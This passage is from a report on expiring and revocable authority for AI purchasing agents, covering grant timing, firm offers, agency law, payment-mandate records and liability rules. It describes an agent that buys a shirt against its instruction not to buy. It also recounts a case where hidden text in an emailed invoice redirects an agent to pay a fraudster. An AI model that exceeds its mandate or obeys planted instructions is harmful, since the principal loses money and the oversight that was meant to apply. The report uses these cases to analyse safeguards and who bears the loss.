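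Phones and browsers already offer permissions that expire, but there is little research on their drawbacks for users. Existing studies mostly show problems with permanent permissions. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) found that when Android asked once and then kept the answer, the saved answer went against the user's later wishes about one time in seven. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, people accepted 84% of requests but were not comfortable with 10% of those they accepted.

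People also forget what they have allowed. In *I do (not) need that Feature!*, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) followed 132 Android users for two weeks and regularly asked them what their apps could access. When an app had a permission, users knew it only 49% of the time, and 21% of the time they believed they had denied it. Some of the phones offered one-time permissions, but the researchers' software checked settings only every two hours and would have missed most of them, so the study can't show whether people found one-time permissions useful or annoying.

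According to Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome*, a website granted access with "Allow this time" loses it when the page closes, after five minutes in the background, or 16 hours after the grant, whichever comes first. Returning to the page restarts the five-minute timer but not the 16-hour one, and a camera or microphone that is still in use delays the five-minute timer. Once access ends, the user sees another prompt on the next visit. Bruaroey's *One-time permissions are here to stay!* (2025) notes that one-time access is the default for cameras and microphones in Firefox and Safari.

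The 16-hour ceiling would work just as well for an agent, but the five-minute rule would not. A browser can detect whether a page is on screen, but an agent often works when nobody is watching. A hijacked agent also remains active, so activity is poor evidence that the principal still wants the task to continue.

### Twenty minutes or sixty?

Suppose an agent's tasks take 20 minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, which has many short tasks and a few long ones. If a grant expires after t minutes:

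**share of tasks interrupted = e^(−t/20)**

**average unused authority = t − 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20))**

Unused authority is the time between when a task ends and when its grant expires, and it is zero for an interrupted task. The table's last column assumes that software returns the grant one minute after the task ends.

| Expiry | Tasks interrupted | Average unused authority | With release on completion |
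|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 37% | 7 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 14% | 23 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 5% | 41 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

Without release, the 60-minute expiry prevents most interruptions but leaves the grant usable for an average of 41 minutes after the task ends. Releasing the grant on completion removes nearly all of that time, which makes the 60-minute expiry a much better choice for most tasks. Even if release failed for one task in 20, the average would be only about 3 minutes. Conventional software should handle the release, because a hijacked agent might never report that it had finished.

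How long an interruption delays a task depends on who is available to deal with it. If the principal is away for eight hours, a 20-minute expiry delays the average task by about three hours and a 60-minute expiry by 24 minutes. Real workloads may include more very long tasks than this distribution does, so a company should use its own records to choose the expiry.

### Ways to interrupt less

One remedy is to **renew short grants up to a fixed ceiling**. If software renews a 20-minute grant at most twice, and only while the task is still running, it interrupts 5% of tasks, the same as a 60-minute expiry. But it leaves an average of 11 minutes of unused authority instead of 41, even if the grant isn't released when the task finishes. As with a lease, the principal can stop the agent within 20 minutes by refusing the next renewal. A renewal must not reset the spending cap, or a $500 grant with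 two renewals would allow $1,500.

A ceiling is awkward for a task with no predictable end, such as watching for returned concert tickets. Software could approve low-risk renewals automatically. The ticket agent's permission to look at seats could renew every hour for a week, while its permission to pay would still need the principal's approval. The principal should decide which renewals count as low-risk. Salerno and colleagues warn against inferring that choice from repeated approvals, which may reflect fatigue.

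The principal could instead **approve a whole plan** at the start. Users seem to give plans more thought, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3% of single permission requests. They probably reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, so the figures don't show that users would notice a dangerous step. Plan approval also helps less when something unexpected happens, because the principal has to decide again if the plan changes.

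An unavoidable interruption should come at a safe stopping point. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when an agent should pause for confirmation. It weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these pauses to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

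Zhou and colleagues didn't study expiring grants, but timing matters for those too. A grant that expires halfway through a database migration may leave the database unusable. To prevent this, software can block any step that won't fit into the remaining time. With three minutes left, a ten-minute migration would have to wait for a renewal, and the principal could refuse to renew while the database was still intact.

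## Can others rely on a commitment that expires or can be withdrawn?

Tight limits also affect the people an agent deals with. A principal wants to be able to stop the agent at any moment, but a seller who has turned away other buyers wants the deal to go through.

### Why an easy way out weakens a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling made the case against easy withdrawal in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A promise influences other people only if they expect its maker to keep it, and they have more reason to expect this when breaking it would harm the maker or be impossible. One of Schelling's examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other side would have no remedy if the company broke its word.

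An agent whose authority can end at any time has a similar problem. Sellers may refuse to hold seats for it, or may demand full payment in advance.

Schelling also observed that a negotiator with no authority to offer more can refuse more convincingly. A $500 cap could therefore help an agent bargain if the seller believes the principal won't raise it. But a seller who can read the cap learns that the principal would pay up to $500, which is a good reason to show the cap only to the payment companies.

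### Spending 40 to earn 100

Suppose a supplier has to spend 40 on an order before delivery and receives 100 on completion. If the buyer withdraws, the supplier gets nothing and can't sell the unfinished work. With q as the chance of withdrawal:

**expected profit = (1 − q) × 100 − 40**

This is positive only if q is below 60%. If the supplier thinks withdrawal is more likely than that, it turns down the order, even though both sides would gain from a completed deal.

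If the buyer pays a deposit D, which counts towards the price and which the supplier keeps if the buyer withdraws, the supplier accepts when q is below 60 ÷ (100 − D). The last column gives the supplier's break-even price if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is 70%.

| Deposit | Supplier accepts a price of 100 if the chance of withdrawal is | Break-even price at a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 60% | 133 |
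| 20 | Below 75% | 87 |
| 40 | Anything below 100% | 40 |

Without a deposit, buyers who complete their orders pay higher prices to cover the cost of those who don't. A buyer who expects to go ahead should therefore prefer a deposit and a lower price.

### Firm offers

The right to withdraw a commitment makes it harder to rely on than an expiry date does. A commitment can expire soon and still be binding until then, because expiry and revocability are separate choices. A seller who knows that an offer lapses on Friday at 18:00 can plan around that deadline, but not if the buyer may withdraw the offer on Thursday.

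Commercial law already has commitments that expire or can be withdrawn. Under the traditional rule in US contract law, someone who makes an offer can usually withdraw it before acceptance, even after promising to keep it open, unless the other side has paid for that promise. Section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which US states have adopted with some variations, makes an exception for a "firm offer". If a merchant offers to buy or sell goods in a signed writing that promises to keep the offer open, the merchant can't withdraw it for the stated time, or for a reasonable time if none is stated, even if nobody paid for the promise. In either case, the protection lasts at most three months.

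Article 16 of the UN sales convention, which covers many sales between businesses in different countries, also makes some offers irrevocable. A buyer or seller can normally withdraw an offer until the other side sends its acceptance. They can't do so if the offer indicates that it is irrevocable, "whether by stating a fixed time for acceptance or otherwise", or if the other side reasonably relied on the offer being irrevocable and acted on that basis.

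The same message can have different effects under the two rules. Suppose a restaurant company's agent offers to buy 200 chairs, "valid until Friday, 18:00". Under the UCC, this may only set an expiry, leaving the company free to withdraw on Thursday. Under the convention, it may also be a promise not to withdraw before then, although lawyers disagree about whether a date alone is enough. An agent's offer should therefore state when it expires and whether the principal can withdraw it sooner.

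The concert buyer would need another arrangement, because an ordinary fan isn't a merchant and admission to a concert may not count as goods. The fan could pay $10 for an option, which is a right to buy the seats at a fixed price until noon on Friday. The seller then has to hold the seats, and the fan loses only the $10 by deciding not to buy.

Firm offers also use up an agent's cap. An agent with a $500 cap that makes three firm offers of $480 could owe $1,440 if all three sellers accept. The verifier should reserve the full amount of each offer until it lapses.

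### Ending the mandate without ending the deal

Revoking a mandate ends the agent's authority to make new commitments, but it doesn't normally cancel a deal the agent made while it had authority.

The seats on hold until Friday noon are a harder case, because the answer depends on what the agent promised. If it only asked the box office to hold them, the principal can let the hold lapse. If it promised to buy them, and the box office kept them off sale in return, the principal may owe compensation even though the agent can no longer pay for the seats.

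The cross-chain orders on Ethereum separate these stages in software. The user can typically cancel until a solver starts the order and the money goes into escrow. After that, the solver can spend its own tokens without the risk that the user will back out.

Other sellers can protect themselves in similar ways:

- **Deposits** are simple because the seller already has the money when the mandate ends.
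- **Cancellation fees** can match the seller's loss more closely, for example by rising from 10 to 40 as the supplier does the work. But the seller has to be able to collect the fee after the agent's authority has gone, so the principal has to authorise it separately and count it towards the cap. US courts may also refuse to enforce a fee that is far above any reasonable estimate of the loss.
- **Escrow** protects both sides if its terms cover cancellation. A third party could hold the full 100, pay it to the supplier on delivery, pay 40 if the buyer cancels after work starts, and return everything if the supplier misses the deadline.

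### When the seller hasn't heard

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if what the principal has communicated leads it to reasonably believe that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads the counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent may act.

Ending actual authority doesn't automatically end apparent authority. If a company dismisses its buyer but doesn't tell a regular supplier, the supplier may still be able to hold the company to the buyer's next order. The company could have warned the supplier, which had no reason to ask whether the buyer still worked there. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, apparent authority lasts until the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the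 agent has actual authority.

Applied to the ticket mandate, which expires on Friday at 18:00, these principles suggest the following results:

| What happens | Does the purchase bind the principal? |
|---|---|
| The agent buys on Thursday afternoon | Yes, through actual authority |
| The principal revokes at 20:00 on Thursday, and the agent buys at 20:05 from a seller who hasn't heard | Probably, through apparent authority |
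| The seller hears of the revocation at 20:02 | No |
| The agent buys on Saturday from a seller who has read the mandate | No |

An expiry protects the principal better than revocation in one respect, because a merchant who reads the mandate knows in advance when it ends. AP2 version 0.2 has no revocation message, so a merchant could often argue that a revoked mandate still looked valid.

These predictions come from rules for human agents. The Restatement treats a computer program as its user's tool rather than a legal agent. The law firm TLT says that traditional agency assumes clear instructions and an accountable agent, which are harder to establish when a generative model responds to changing data.

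Another law firm's guide, Linklaters' *Agentic payments*, discusses whether AI agents can conclude valid contracts without direct human involvement. In most of the US they can, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. It is less clear what happens when a program does something its user never contemplated. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal, but an AI agent has no money, so the principal's claim would have to be against the company that supplied the agent.

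### What AP2's records can prove

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

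The retailer accepted the order because the agent had a valid access token, possibly from an approval weeks earlier. The restriction on buying existed only in the agent company's systems.

AP2 would make this dispute much easier to resolve. A search needs no payment mandate, so a charge without one would be strong evidence that the user hadn't authorised the purchase. If there were a mandate, the records would show which terms the user had approved and which basket the agent had bought. But AP2 helps only if the merchant and the payment companies use it and keep the records.

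AP2's records are less useful when an agent obeys its limits but chooses badly. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment is within budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. A signature can't prove that the agent understood the family's wishes or was free of outside incentives.

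A more detailed mandate would have prevented some of this. It could have specified the dates, required checked bags, and made the agent ask before buying anything non-refundable. A merchant's software could check the dates and bags, and the payment provider could refuse a non-refundable fare if it received the fare data. But no one could list in a mandate everything a family might dislike about a hotel.

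The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, deals with part of the evidence problem. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would have the standards agency NIST identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. Fortune notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the agent company's records with those of the retailer and the payment service.

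### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

**Banks** have to handle disputes about instructions they may never have seen. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way to share that information. At Mastercard, president Ed McLaughlin wants to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, and wants a person to be able to refuse, as Umoh reports in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*

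The payment company FIS told Congress on 2 December 2026 that the existing rules of whichever payment system an agent uses should govern liability, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). This would avoid separate rules for agents, but who is liable could depend on which card the agent used.

Under US rules, a credit card charge is unauthorised if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. For debit cards, if a customer gives someone the card or access code, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. If courts treated agents the same way, a customer who revoked a mandate but didn't tell the bank could still have to pay.

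Merchants can reasonably object to refunding a purchase when they delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 finance and risk managers at British online retailers. It found that 58% thought agents had already bought from them, though more than half of those only suspected it. Only 41% of the managers surveyed were very confident in the rules on liability.

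Many **consumers** want to be able to cancel an agent's purchases. In a survey by the payment company Worldpay, cited by the Payments Association, 58% of British consumers called being able to do so within 24 hours essential, and 46% wanted clear spending limits. EU law already gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but it exempts concerts and other leisure events on a specific date because the organiser may be unable to resell the place. A universal right to cancel agents' purchases would shift that risk to the organiser. American Express has instead introduced its own protection for purchases by agents.

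At the panel PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This makes sense if the instructions were clear, since neither the customer nor the merchant can fix the model, but less sense if they were vague. Wagman suggests assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it most easily. For the tickets with a blocked view, the seller would bear the loss if the listing hid the problem. The AI provider would bear it if the agent ignored both a clear listing and a request for a good view, and the principal would bear it if they asked only for "two tickets".

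### When a fraudster fools the agent

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* describes a small British business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

British rules provide for refunds in two cases, but the business might not qualify in either. Banks refund unauthorised payments, but the business consented in advance when it let the agent pay invoices. A separate scheme refunds people whom a fraudster tricks into paying, but its rules don't make clear whether it applies when the fraudster tricks software.

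A narrower mandate would strengthen the business's claim. If the agent had permission to pay only existing suppliers at verified bank details, the business could argue that the payment was unauthorised, whereas a general permission to pay invoices might cover it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that when an agent has £100 a month to spend, it is unclear which payments count as unauthorised, because the user hasn't approved any of them individually. The firm suggests that regulators might split authorisation into stages, starting with whether the user allowed the agent to act within certain limits.

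### The proposed EU Payment Services Regulation

The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that EU countries currently apply PSD2, a 2015 directive, to payments made by agents, with no special regime for them. It expects the outcome of disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

The proposed Payment Services Regulation (PSR) would replace much of PSD2, but it is not yet law. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament must still give the text a second reading before it can be signed and published. Large changes are unlikely because, according to Mondaq, the chair of the responsible committee promised in May to recommend the text without amendment.

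Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, payment providers must offer spending limits. A bank's limit could back up a mandate's cap, although it might cover a whole account rather than one task. A transaction that a fraudster initiates or changes counts as unauthorised, and the provider is liable for the full amount. This might help the business with the false invoice, if altering what the agent reads counts as changing the transaction. It wouldn't help the family with flights for the wrong weekend, because no fraudster was involved.

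The PSR could also make purchases harder when the principal is away. EU rules generally require strong customer authentication, such as a fingerprint combined with a registered phone, for online payments. Merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), such as monthly subscription payments, can be exempt. Berryman's *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* (2026) argues that a purchase the customer requested doesn't qualify for this exemption, because the customer set the payment in motion and gave the mandate to the agent rather than the merchant. The exemption also applies only to payments "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

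If tickets go on sale at 02:00, the principal may therefore have to wake up and approve the payment unless another exemption applies. The fingerprint they gave when signing the AP2 mandate might not be enough, because PSD2 ties authentication for online payments to a specific amount and payee, and the agent then had only a $500 maximum. Berryman notes that a standing mandate to the merchant itself could still qualify for the exemption. The principal could then sleep through the sale, but the box office would have continuing permission to charge them.
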